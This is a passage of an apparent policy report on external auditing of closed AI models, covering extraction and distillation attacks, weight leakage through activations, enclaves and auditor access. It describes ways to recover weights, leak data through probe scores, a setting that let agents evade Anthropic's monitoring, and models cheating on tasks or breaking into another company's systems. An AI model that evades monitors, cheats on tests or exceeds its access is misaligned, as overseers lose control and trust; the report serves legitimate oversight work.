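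Query limits suit audits well because extracting parts of a model takes far more queries than auditing it. Carlini and colleagues report needing up to 2 million queries to find Ada's dimension and up to 20 million to recover its last layer. An auditor who asks 1,000 questions 20 times each sends 20,000. On a public interface, one attacker can pose as many customers, so a provider has to track and pool every customer's queries, which Carlini and colleagues note is a privacy risk. With one named auditor, the provider only has to count that auditor's queries.

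An older defence has hindered auditors most. OpenAI's interface once returned log-probabilities for text the customer supplied as well as for the model's replies, but OpenAI removed the log-probabilities for supplied text in 2023. Auditors need them for importance sampling with an altered copy of the model, and for finding the probability that the model outputs one particular overdose. A developer could restore the feature for vetted auditors only.

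Given how cheaply a provider can block the 2024 attacks by removing logit bias, extraction is a weak reason to refuse an auditor log-probabilities.

### Distillation with and without log-probabilities

*JudgeStealer* (2026), a paper on copying a model's ability to grade answers, distinguishes recovering a model's components from copying its behaviour. Distillation copies behaviour. Developers routinely distil their own large models (the "teachers") into smaller, less expensive ones (the "students"). Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, distinguishes this authorised use from distillation without the original developer's consent.

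Suppose the teacher's next token is "Paris" with a probability of 0.6, "Lyon" with 0.3 and "Geneva" with 0.1. A student that trains on log-probabilities sees all three figures and adjusts its own probabilities p to reduce

$$-\sum_y q(y)\log p(y)$$

where q is the teacher's probability for token y. If only text is available, the student sees one sampled token, perhaps "Paris", and reduces −log p("Paris"). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as the teacher's probabilities collapsing onto the sampled token, so that distillation becomes ordinary training on the teacher's text.

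The text-only quantity, averaged over many samples, equals the one in the formula. Text therefore carries the same signal with more noise, just as a graded answer carries the same information about an error rate as next-token scoring. Estimating the 0.6 to within 5 points from text would take about 370 samples of that token. In practice, a student model doesn't need that precision at any one point, because it learns from millions of similar points.

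Even a short list of log-probabilities is useful to a distiller. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) uses a method that keeps only the teacher's most likely tokens at each position, an approach that others adopted to save storage and computing. The student writes the text and the teacher scores it, so the teacher has to supply probabilities for text it didn't write. OpenAI removed this feature in 2023. Auditors need it for importance sampling, but a provider can't offer it to them publicly without also offering it to distillers.

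It is less clear how much log-probabilities speed up imitation. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) directly compares students trained on a teacher's logits, on its text alone and without the teacher. The teacher had an implanted backdoor behaviour, and the researchers scored how much of it each student had picked up.

| Experiment | No teacher | Text only | Logits | Share of the effect from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
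| Qwen | 0.013 | 0.398 | 0.513 | 77% |
| Llama | 0.030 | 0.108 | 0.190 | 49% |

The figures are averages over three runs. In one of the three Qwen runs, the 95% interval for the difference between text and logits included zero. Logits gave 1.3 to 2 times the effect of text, a modest advantage. The experiment measured only one planted trait, and general skills such as coding might transfer differently.

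*The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) finds that training on a mixture of sampled text and probabilities works better than training on either alone, which suggests that text is more than an inferior substitute for probabilities. Withholding log-probabilities makes imitation less efficient, but a distiller still has most of what they need.

### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

American developers say competitors have distilled their models on a very large scale. According to Just Security, as early as 2024 Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to the Chinese developer DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the White House adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that it had distilled OpenAI's models.

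Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic based the attributions on IP addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. TechInformed reported that none of the three had responded publicly.

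According to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026), Anthropic told American senators in June that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude. By September, Anthropic's estimates were much higher. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic accuses seven Chinese companies and gives figures for five.

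| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

That month the American government made similar accusations. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that three agencies named six Chinese companies and said billions of tokens had been taken since 2024. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that on 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

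The Chinese side has mostly denied wrongdoing or declined to comment. TechRadar quotes the Chinese Embassy in Washington saying that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property. Alibaba didn't answer a request for comment in June from the state newspaper Global Times. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, a former research dean at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common industry technique and the accusation an attempt to hold China back.

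After Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July, the company's head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, responded to the charge by saying that K3's gains came from an original design and not from copying existing models (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). The same article says that Dean Ball, an OpenAI strategist who had criticised K3, accepted that distillation could not account for its performance. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers also pointed to a lack of evidence.

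Much of this disagreement is about how far distillation explains the quality of Chinese models, and that can't be determined from the number of exchanges. Anthropic says distillation produced significant gains in its own research with fewer exchanges than these. Outsiders can't check the counts because the logs are private. But the accusations are detailed and consistent enough to show what a provider fears. The material in question is text, since Anthropic describes the companies as seeking Claude's written reasoning, code and use of tools.

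Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and returned Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. If this is true, an auditor who tested Kimi through the same service could have unknowingly measured Claude's error rate.

### A few auditors or a public interface?

An auditor who measures error rates collects far less text than a distiller, and that text is less valuable. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, by Anthropic's count. At that rate, collecting the 20,000 answers in the audit above would take about ten minutes. CNAS (2026), a report from an American security think tank, explains that distillers choose prompts that target particular skills. Short answers about voting deadlines or drug doses would teach a competitor's model little about programming.

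Tests for rare failures are an exception because they can require so many answers. The forecasting experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku used at least a million, several times the number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. A developer could reasonably ask an auditor to run such a test on the developer's own machines and take away only the grades.

A provider also has more control over an auditor it knows. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) notes that these attacks use many queries that each look plausible, so the evidence appears only in traffic over time. An attacker on a public interface can spread that traffic over thousands of accounts, while a vetted auditor has one account, a contract and a reputation to lose. Anthropic reports no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use. This is only weak evidence,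 since Anthropic may have missed some attempts.

However, providers need to vet auditors carefully before giving them special access. Anthropic listed security research programmes, educational accounts and startup schemes among the routes that people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts, and it has since tightened its checks on these routes. Attackers also steal legitimate customers' access keys, so an auditor with special access has to protect its own systems.

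The risk per answer also depends on what the auditor can see. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may lag behind American models at hacking because Anthropic's filters keep hacking material out of the answers a distiller could collect. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the American models with those filters off and saw abilities the public can hardly reach. The answers it collected would be much more useful to a thief than those collected by an auditor measuring error rates. That auditor should test the product with its filters on, because customers use it that way.

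For these reasons, offering log-probabilities to a few auditors is much less risky than offering them to the public. The developer could supply them for the final answer only, without logit bias and with a cap on requests, and the auditor would keep nearly all the benefits described in earlier sections. The theft of complete weights is a separate and much larger risk, which the next section covers.

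Measures against distillation can also harm audits that rely only on text. Claude now summarises its reasoning, partly to make stolen transcripts less useful for training, and OpenAI doesn't show its models' raw reasoning either. Sheahan and Carroll found that predictions of concealed uncertainty are less accurate when the grader can't see the raw reasoning. Anthropic said in February that it was also developing safeguards to make outputs less useful for illicit distillation without affecting legitimate customers. An auditor who follows the earlier advice to test through ordinary accounts, sending thousands of similar questions, may look like a distiller and lose those accounts or get different answers than other users do. Comparing the answers with those from an official account, as suggested earlier, would help reveal such a difference.

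## What can leak from activations and weights, and how can it be prevented?

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model. The 2024 extraction attacks recovered only the last layer, and distillation produces an imitation that may fall short of the original. The thief can run the copy on any sufficiently powerful computers and get the same answers as from the original, and the developer has no account to close. At two bytes per weight, a model with 65 billion weights takes up 130 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

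A thief who copies a model's weights can also alter them. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, give the example of WormGPT, a tool for criminals. Its creator claimed to have fine-tuned GPT-J, a model anyone can download, on material about malware. A developer's filters and misuse monitoring run on its own servers, so they don't restrain a copy that runs elsewhere. The developer also can't recall a stolen copy or cancel it like a stolen password, so the copy can be used indefinitely.

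In February 2023 Meta let approved researchers download its first LLaMA model, and within days the full model had leaked onto the file-sharing network BitTorrent, according to a letter to Meta published by the Office of Senator Josh Hawley (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that anyone could then download the model, tamper with it and use it as they wished. Meta said it would continue its open research practices.

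The LLaMA release resembled an audit in that Meta gave the weights to approved outsiders and relied on them to keep the files private. But Meta was supporting research in general, and the recipients included government organisations as well as researchers. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal said Meta's vetting and safeguards "appear to have been minimal" (*Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). An audit would involve far fewer people. If each recipient has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the file, a leak is 63% likely with 1,000 recipients and 0.5% likely with five. The case is a strong argument against sending weights to auditors, but auditors can work with weights without receiving them.

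### How activations can give away weights

Raw activations can reveal almost as much as the weights themselves. In the toy model from the previous section, an outsider who saw only logits could recover the last layer up to a change of coordinates. An auditor who also sees the hidden vectors can remove that ambiguity by solving for the layer:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&2\\4&3\\5&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\\2&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

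The right-hand side is the layer's exact weights. The same calculation works for any matrix multiplication inside the model if the auditor can read its inputs and outputs. The non-linear steps that confined the 2024 attacks to the last layer don't prevent it. If a matrix takes 8,192 numbers as input, about 8,192 tokens with independent activations are enough to recover it, apart from rounding errors. An audit of 1,000 answers easily contains that many tokens.

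Gradients can reveal weights even more directly. In the toy model, the gradient of token D's logit with respect to the hidden vector is (2, −1), which is token D's row of the last layer's weight matrix.

The amount of data that leaves the developer is therefore a useful measure of risk. In a model with 80 layers and hidden vectors of 8,192 numbers, saving one vector per layer takes 1.3 megabytes per token. Saving them for 1,000 answers of 200 tokens takes 262 gigabytes, twice the size of the 65-billion-weight model above. A probe reduces each answer to one score, so the scores for 1,000 answers take only a few kilobytes.

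A developer can make weights harder to steal by limiting how much data an auditor can take out. At one megabyte a day, removing 130 gigabytes of weights would take over 350 years. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an interface that gives auditors analytical results but not parameters, combined with controls on what data leaves. A data limit doesn't protect short secrets, such as a password or a system prompt, which would fit within a single day's limit.

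### The RUSI taskforce's risk ratings

The RUSI report comes from a taskforce that drew on 39 experts and held three workshops in late 2025. The report's Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each kind of access could help someone cause each kind of harm. The table shows the parts most relevant to an audit of error rates.

| Access | Model theft | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safety controls | Accidental exposure |
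|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries, including logits | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Configuration, such as system prompts | Not applicable | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Evaluation data and results | Not applicable | Low | Medium | High |

"High" means the attack would be much harder without this access, and "medium" means the access helps but isn't the main route. The ratings describe what an attacker could do with the access, not how likely an auditor is to leak something. Hurel and colleagues call them "merely indicative". They combined published research, reported incidents and expert opinion. Google, which has a commercial interest in the question, supported the project.

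The taskforce considers write access the riskiest kind overall, but it is of little use in an error-rate audit. System prompts are much more useful, and the matrix doesn't associate them with model theft. The matrix has no row for usage records, where the main concern is users' privacy.

The matrix can't be used to decide whether an auditor should get log-probabilities, because one row covers both plain text and logits. That row's medium rating for theft reflects distillation and automated copying through queries, and distillation works with text alone. The row for reading internals likewise covers both activations and weights, so an auditor who receives a few probe scores gets the same risk rating as one who downloads the model.

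To prevent theft, the taskforce recommends session logs, staff screening, environments that block exports, and contracts that require auditors to destroy data afterwards. It also recommends login credentials that expire automatically, because an attacker can get in through an auditor's forgotten account. It makes developers responsible for the technical controls, and both developers and auditors responsible for most of the others.

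### Interfaces and on-site work

Structured access keeps the model on the developer's machines and lets the auditor run analyses on it remotely. Casper and colleagues describe a broad form, "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any process on the model but can't copy its parameters. With it, an auditor could train probes, compute log-probabilities for supplied text or run a gradient search for inputs that cause errors. The developer would have to check the results before releasing them, because a process that returns raw activations could reveal the weights, as shown above.

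If auditors can reach an interface over the internet, thieves can attack it. Leaked access keys can stay valid for months, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The paper favours bringing auditors into the developer's offices, where the developer can supply the computers, supervise the work and inspect any notes before the auditors leave. On-site auditors could in principle compute anything that the developer's staff can. They may also overhear conversations or see unrelated projects, so the paper recommends separating them from other work and making them wait before joining a competitor.

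Two on-site projects took place in 2026, though neither measured factual errors. In March, an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks alone testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. The tester found that changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify an agent's traffic, so the agent was much less likely to be monitored. METR said the flaw would have been very hard to see without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

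In July and August, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Working on site doesn't guarantee access to the model, so auditors who need probe scores or log-probabilities should have that access written into the agreement before they arrive.

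### Secure enclaves

With an interface or a visit, the developer can still see what the auditor is testing. A secure enclave can hide both the weights from the auditor and the auditor's questions from the developer. Its chip encrypts everything in memory. When the software loads, the chip computes a hash of it, a short code that changes if the software does, and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Each side checks that the hash matches the software they agreed on before sending in its weights or questions. Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that it isn't colluding with the company that runs the computer.

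The first pilot tested the procedure, but not how well it protects secrets. In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined, working with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, ran GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a public biology dataset. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that this took 28 minutes. Transfers and computing took 71 seconds, and the rest was spent writing and approving the computation, even with everyone on the same call. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) says only that the evaluation took under two hours. The outside researcher could see the model's architecture, which a developer would not want for a secret model.

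A second pilot, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2026, protected real secrets. Outside evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model, in an enclave. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the prompts. One set of prompts, from the industry consortium MLCommons, had never been used on any model. The tests concerned harmful content, but secret prompts are just as valuable for measuring factual errors.

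*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes three gaps in this protection. Some of Google's code was proprietary, so the evaluators couldn't inspect all of it, which they knew and accepted. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the exact operating system from its source code to confirm the hash. Google's services signed and verified the hash on Google's cloud, so the evaluators had to trust Google more than the method is meant to require. The paper gives the computing overhead as under 5%, but that figure comes from an article by NVIDIA, which makes the chip, not from the pilot.

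Reading activations in an enclave takes longer. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, describe an experiment by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain on GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, using eight NVIDIA H200 chips. Encryption added 6.7% to the running time in ordinary use and 33.4% when the software also captured activations. The article comes from Tinfoil, the company that supplied the enclave. It also gives detailed timings for another configuration:

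| | Encryption off | Encryption on | Added by encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% |
| Slower mode needed for capture | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% |
| Same mode, capturing activations | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% |

Normally the graphics chip replays a recorded sequence of operations for each token. To capture activations, the main processor has to send the operations one at a time, and the enclave encrypts every exchange between the processor and the chip. The percentages understate the total slowdown, because sending operations one at a time more than triples the time even without encryption. Capturing activations in the enclave took 4.9 times as long as running the model normally outside it. The extra time would hardly matter for 1,000 answers, but it could be expensive for the million or more that some tests of rare failures need.

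Larger models also need many chips working together. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between chips could reveal proprietary information. They left this problem to future research.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a chip. The developer first publishes a hash of the weights, which identifies the file without revealing it. With each result, the developer supplies a proof that running the agreed calculation on weights with that hash gives that result. In principle, the auditor could verify any score or log-probability this way, but only if both sides have specified the calculation in advance.

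For a hallucination probe, the proof has to cover the model's entire run, which produces the activations, and not just the probe's own much smaller calculation. Proofs are probably still too inefficient for such large computations, as Charnock and colleagues noted in their earlier paper on access, so an auditor planning work on a frontier model today should look first at enclaves or on-site checks.

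### A probe that the developer runs

An auditor who wants the benefit of a probe doesn't need to take away any activations. The following procedure would estimate a chatbot's error rate in real use:

1. The developer draws 100,000 answers at random from its usage records and gives the auditor a hash of each conversation.
2. The auditor supplies 1,000 graded answers from an earlier test and the code to train a probe on them. The developer runs these answers through the model and trains the probe.
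3. The developer uses the probe to flag suspicious answers among the 100,000, and sends the auditor a list of flags. The activations and the probe's weights stay inside.
4. The auditor then picks 1,000 of the 100,000 answers at random. Experts grade them at the developer's offices, with users' names removed, after checking each conversation against its hash.
5. The auditor combines the flags and the grades using prediction-powered inference, the correction described earlier.

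The list of flags is about 12 kilobytes, roughly a ten-millionth of the size of a 65-billion-weight model. The developer could send less by returning only the total number of flags and the flags for the 1,000 graded answers.

A probe saves few expert labels, as calculated earlier, so this procedure is worthwhile mainly when grading is expensive. It could also let outsiders measure how well probes detect errors in a closed model, which they can't do now. The developer would return a score for each of the 1,000 graded answers, and the auditor would calculate the AUROC.

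The auditor can replace the probe with a scoring rule. For example, the code could compute the probability that the model answers each of 1,000 questions with a particular tenfold overdose. The auditor would receive 1,000 numbers, and the developer wouldn't have to restore log-probabilities for supplied text on its public interface.

### What could still leak

A dishonest auditor could design probes whose scores reveal the activations. For example, a linear probe with weights (1, 0) and no constant depends only on the first hidden number. On the toy model's first prompt, that number is 3 and the probe's score is 0.953, so the auditor can calculate the 3 from the score. With 8,192 such probes, one for each number, the auditor could recover an entire 8,192-number hidden vector.

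If the developer rounded the score to 0.95, the auditor could still work out that the hidden number is between 2.8 and 3.1, and could narrow that range by varying the probe's constant. The developer should therefore train the probe itself, as in the procedure above, and limit how many probes the auditor can submit.

The auditor's code might also hide stolen data in its output, for instance by flagging an answer whenever the next bit of a password is 1. The developer can inspect the code and block its access to the network. In the Gemini pilot's design, both sides can keep parts of their code secret if software confirms that those parts use only approved functions. Even if hidden data gets past these safeguards, a list of 100,000 yes-or-no flags can carry at most about 12 kilobytes.

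Totals can reveal information about individual users. Suppose an auditor learns that 152 of 1,000 conversations were flagged, and that the count drops to 151 when one particular conversation is left out. The auditor then knows that conversation was flagged. The developer can prevent this by refusing to report totals for small or overlapping groups.

The auditor also has secrets to protect. A developer who knows the probe and the graded answers could train the next model to avoid being flagged without making fewer errors. The auditor should use new questions for each audit or run the test in an enclave.

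### How to check the result

In the steps above, the developer sends the probe's flags before anyone knows which answers the experts will grade, so false flags can make the estimated error rate less precise but can't bias it. Suppose the true error rate is 10% and an honest probe would flag 26% of the answers, but the developer reports flags for only 6% to look better. The auditor then draws a random sample in which 6% of the answers have flags, and experts find that 10% of the sampled answers are wrong. The corrected estimate is 6% − (6% − 10%), or 10%.

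The developer could cheat more effectively by leaving bad conversations out of the 100,000. The hashes show whether it altered a conversation after the draw, but not whether the draw was random or complete. To guard against this, the auditor can check the number of records against billing data and choose the random numbers for the draw.

Results that experts can't check by grading need stronger proof. If the developer halved every reported probability of an overdose, no feasible number of sampled answers would reveal it. The auditor could watch the developer repeat some of the calculations on site. With 60 randomly chosen repeats, the auditor has a 95% chance of catching a developer who falsified 5% of the results. The auditor should also have the developer repeat the calculations with the largest effect on the estimate, since falsifying a few of those could be enough to distort it.

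A repeated calculation could still use the wrong model. A hash shows that the weights haven't changed, but the auditor also needs evidence that the public product uses them. The UK government's call for information, *Secure AI infrastructure*, asks for ways to verify that systems are running exactly the approved weights. Until such checks exist, the auditor can compare the model's answers with the product's, using the substitution tests described earlier.

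### Costs and precedents

Developers can reasonably object that much of this technology is unfinished. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that developers have not implemented all the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* considers the enclaves ready but says that the tools for examining a model inside them still need building and testing. Secure audits also take a lot of people's time. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review are now a bigger obstacle than computing overhead. In the Gemini pilot, rewriting the proprietary code so that evaluators could inspect it was too much work for the project.

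Other industries have long used simpler methods to protect secrets that outsiders examine, and Charnock and colleagues list several. European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable offices at the bank under inspection, with read-only access to its systems. Nuclear inspectors can visit only agreed points, and the host country may send someone with them. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they have examined. Companies planning a merger use what Brundage and colleagues call clean teams, people who see confidential information but take no part in competitive decisions.

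Patent cases are the closest parallel, because source code, like a model's weights, is valuable and easy to copy. Under the rules of a federal court in California, the opposing side's experts read the code on a secured computer. They can't take copies away, and someone logs every inspection.

These precedents support on-site work more than enclaves or proofs, and on-site work is enough for the procedure above. The experts need a supervised room, and the auditor leaves with flags and grades. But bank and nuclear inspectors have legal powers, and courts can order companies to show their source code. Charnock and colleagues point out that if AI audits remain voluntary, developers who admit auditors take on legal and reputational risks that other developers avoid. A federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could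 also order a developer to hand over an auditor's findings.

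## What access have auditors received, and what do laws and proposals require?

Outside evaluators of closed AI models have worked mostly with text. Since 2025, developers have also shown some evaluators internal documents and the models' hidden reasoning, but published accounts of these evaluations hardly mention log-probabilities or activations. When Brundage and colleagues reviewed current practice in December 2025, most evaluators had the same access as any customer.

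The table covers evaluators that have received more access than that: METR, Apollo Research (which specialises in detecting deception by AI models), the UK's AI Security Institute, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025.

| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Time or scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK institutes | o1 (December 2024) | A version from before release | Capabilities in set domains |
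| METR | GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | An earlier version of the model | One week before release |
| METR | GPT-5 (August 2025) | The model's reasoning, OpenAI's answers to a checklist | Risk of catastrophic loss of control |
| Apollo, UK institute | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Access before release | A week or less |
| US and UK institutes | OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards (2025) | Several versions of filters, filter scores, design details, known weaknesses | Weaknesses in the safeguards |
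| METR | OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b (October 2025) | Information about the tests | Changes OpenAI could make in 14 business days |
| METR | Internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (early 2026) | The most capable internal models, raw reasoning, non-public information | One month |
| METR | GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | Final and "railfree" versions, raw reasoning, a setup guide, answers to a questionnaire | Mainly software tasks |
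| METR | Misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | The internal report only | A fairly light review |
| METR | How far AI speeds up research at Anthropic (October 2026) | A private risk report and extensive other non-public data | Anthropic could redact |

The third column does not include log-probabilities, activations or weights. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that external evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 14 model evaluations since 2024, of which 11 were partnerships with developers. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen. These developers took no part, but evaluators can get the deepest access to their models because anyone can download the weights.

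Auditors had little time in several of the earlier cases. METR received a version of GPT-4.5 a week before release, and OpenAI released a different version. In the exercise described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR had access to four companies' internal models for a month.

Evaluators have depended on what the developer tells them for anything they can't test. METR based its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on OpenAI's assertion that training had given the model no incentive to hide relevant information. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), similar answers about GPT-5 raised confidence that METR's measurements weren't misleading.

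Auditors received fuller documents in 2026. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). For a review of another Anthropic report, METR saw a draft of the company's internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions. An auditor measuring error rates could ask in the same way whether test questions had leaked into the training data and which system prompt the product uses.

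### What the evaluations measured

None of these evaluations was designed to measure how often a product gives its users false answers. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) limited their work on o1 to capabilities in specific domains, and METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether malicious fine-tuning could make gpt-oss-120b dangerous. Capability tests record failures, but on tasks that evaluators chose because success would be dangerous or impressive. A low score on hacking tasks is reassuring, but it doesn't show how often the model gives users the wrong voting deadline.

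METR's time horizon is the nearest thing to a reliability figure. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes to do it, at which a model succeeds half the time. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it found that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

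| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The definition of failure changed the estimate by a factor of more than 20, and the interval for any one definition doesn't include that uncertainty. An audit of clinical notes has the same problem in defining "severe".

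The model's raw reasoning can help with this kind of grading. In METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, an automated review of the model's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. Raw reasoning is less necessary for grading factual answers, because a date is right or wrong however the model arrived at it. The exception is when a model with web search finds the published answer key, but a record of its searches would be enough to detect that.

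### Who decides what is published?

An auditor with extensive access may still be unable to publish what it finds. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the evaluation. METR says it did not change its conclusions because of this review. It also warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information.

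The four companies in the *Frontier Risk Report* had no right to approve the published text, but each could redact its own non-public information or withdraw without METR disclosing that the company had taken part. METR also says it depends on good relations with companies and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main findings.

Silent withdrawal would be particularly damaging in a comparison of error rates. Suppose four chatbots have error rates of 5%, 8%, 12% and 20%, an average of 11.3%. If the developer of the worst one withdraws it before publication, the average falls to 8.3%, and readers cannot tell why. An auditor can prevent this by publishing the list of participants before testing starts.

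Anthropic's terms for external auditors changed during 2026. Anthropic could veto or redact *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it made no redactions. In October, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), the six team members got company hardware, working space and nearly the same rights as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

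METR had deep access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and had the right to say when they depended on redacted material. METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), disagreed with the company in part, finding it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

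Error rates should be easier to interpret after redaction than this kind of judgment. Readers can still interpret an error rate if the developer keeps the conversations secret and the auditor keeps the test questions secret. But they need the definition of an error, the number of answers, how the auditor sampled them, and the abstention rate, so an audit contract should protect those from redaction.

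### Developers' reasons and evaluators' replies

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information on computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows evaluators more than it shows the public. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents the major developers, endorses third-party assessments "where appropriate" to complement companies' internal ones.

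Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Access also takes staff time to set up safeguards and answer questions, and the people who could do this may be busy with the release that the evaluators want to examine.

Evaluators are also targets. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole one of its access keys and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May other attackers probed its public systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither group obtained sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. The damage was limited because the stolen key worked only for public models. An auditor who measures error rates through a product's ordinary interface would run much the same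 risk.

Evaluators don't generally dispute that developers' secrets need protecting. METR calls it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for accidental disclosures. Charnock and colleagues argue that the technical, legal and physical safeguards in the previous section would probably deal with the security risks, and that standard terms and a dedicated contact person would save staff time. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluators need privacy too, because without it outsiders can't fully trust the evaluators' independence or results. Privacy also matters for measuring error rates, since a developer who sees the test questions can train on them.

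The objection about release schedules is weak here. Auditors need to find dangerous capabilities before release, but they can only measure an error rate in use once the product has users. Auditing the released product doesn't delay its release and avoids testing a version that the developer then changes.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods (Article 55). A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how they can comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the Act applies to companies whether or not they sign.

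Signatories to the Code agree to use independent external evaluators, with some exceptions, and to give them "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues explain that "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Appendix 3.4 of the Code names activations, gradients, logits and chains of thought, but only "as appropriate". In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026), Apollo Research interprets that passage as covering in-house evaluators and still asks for guidelines on what counts as state-of-the-art access.

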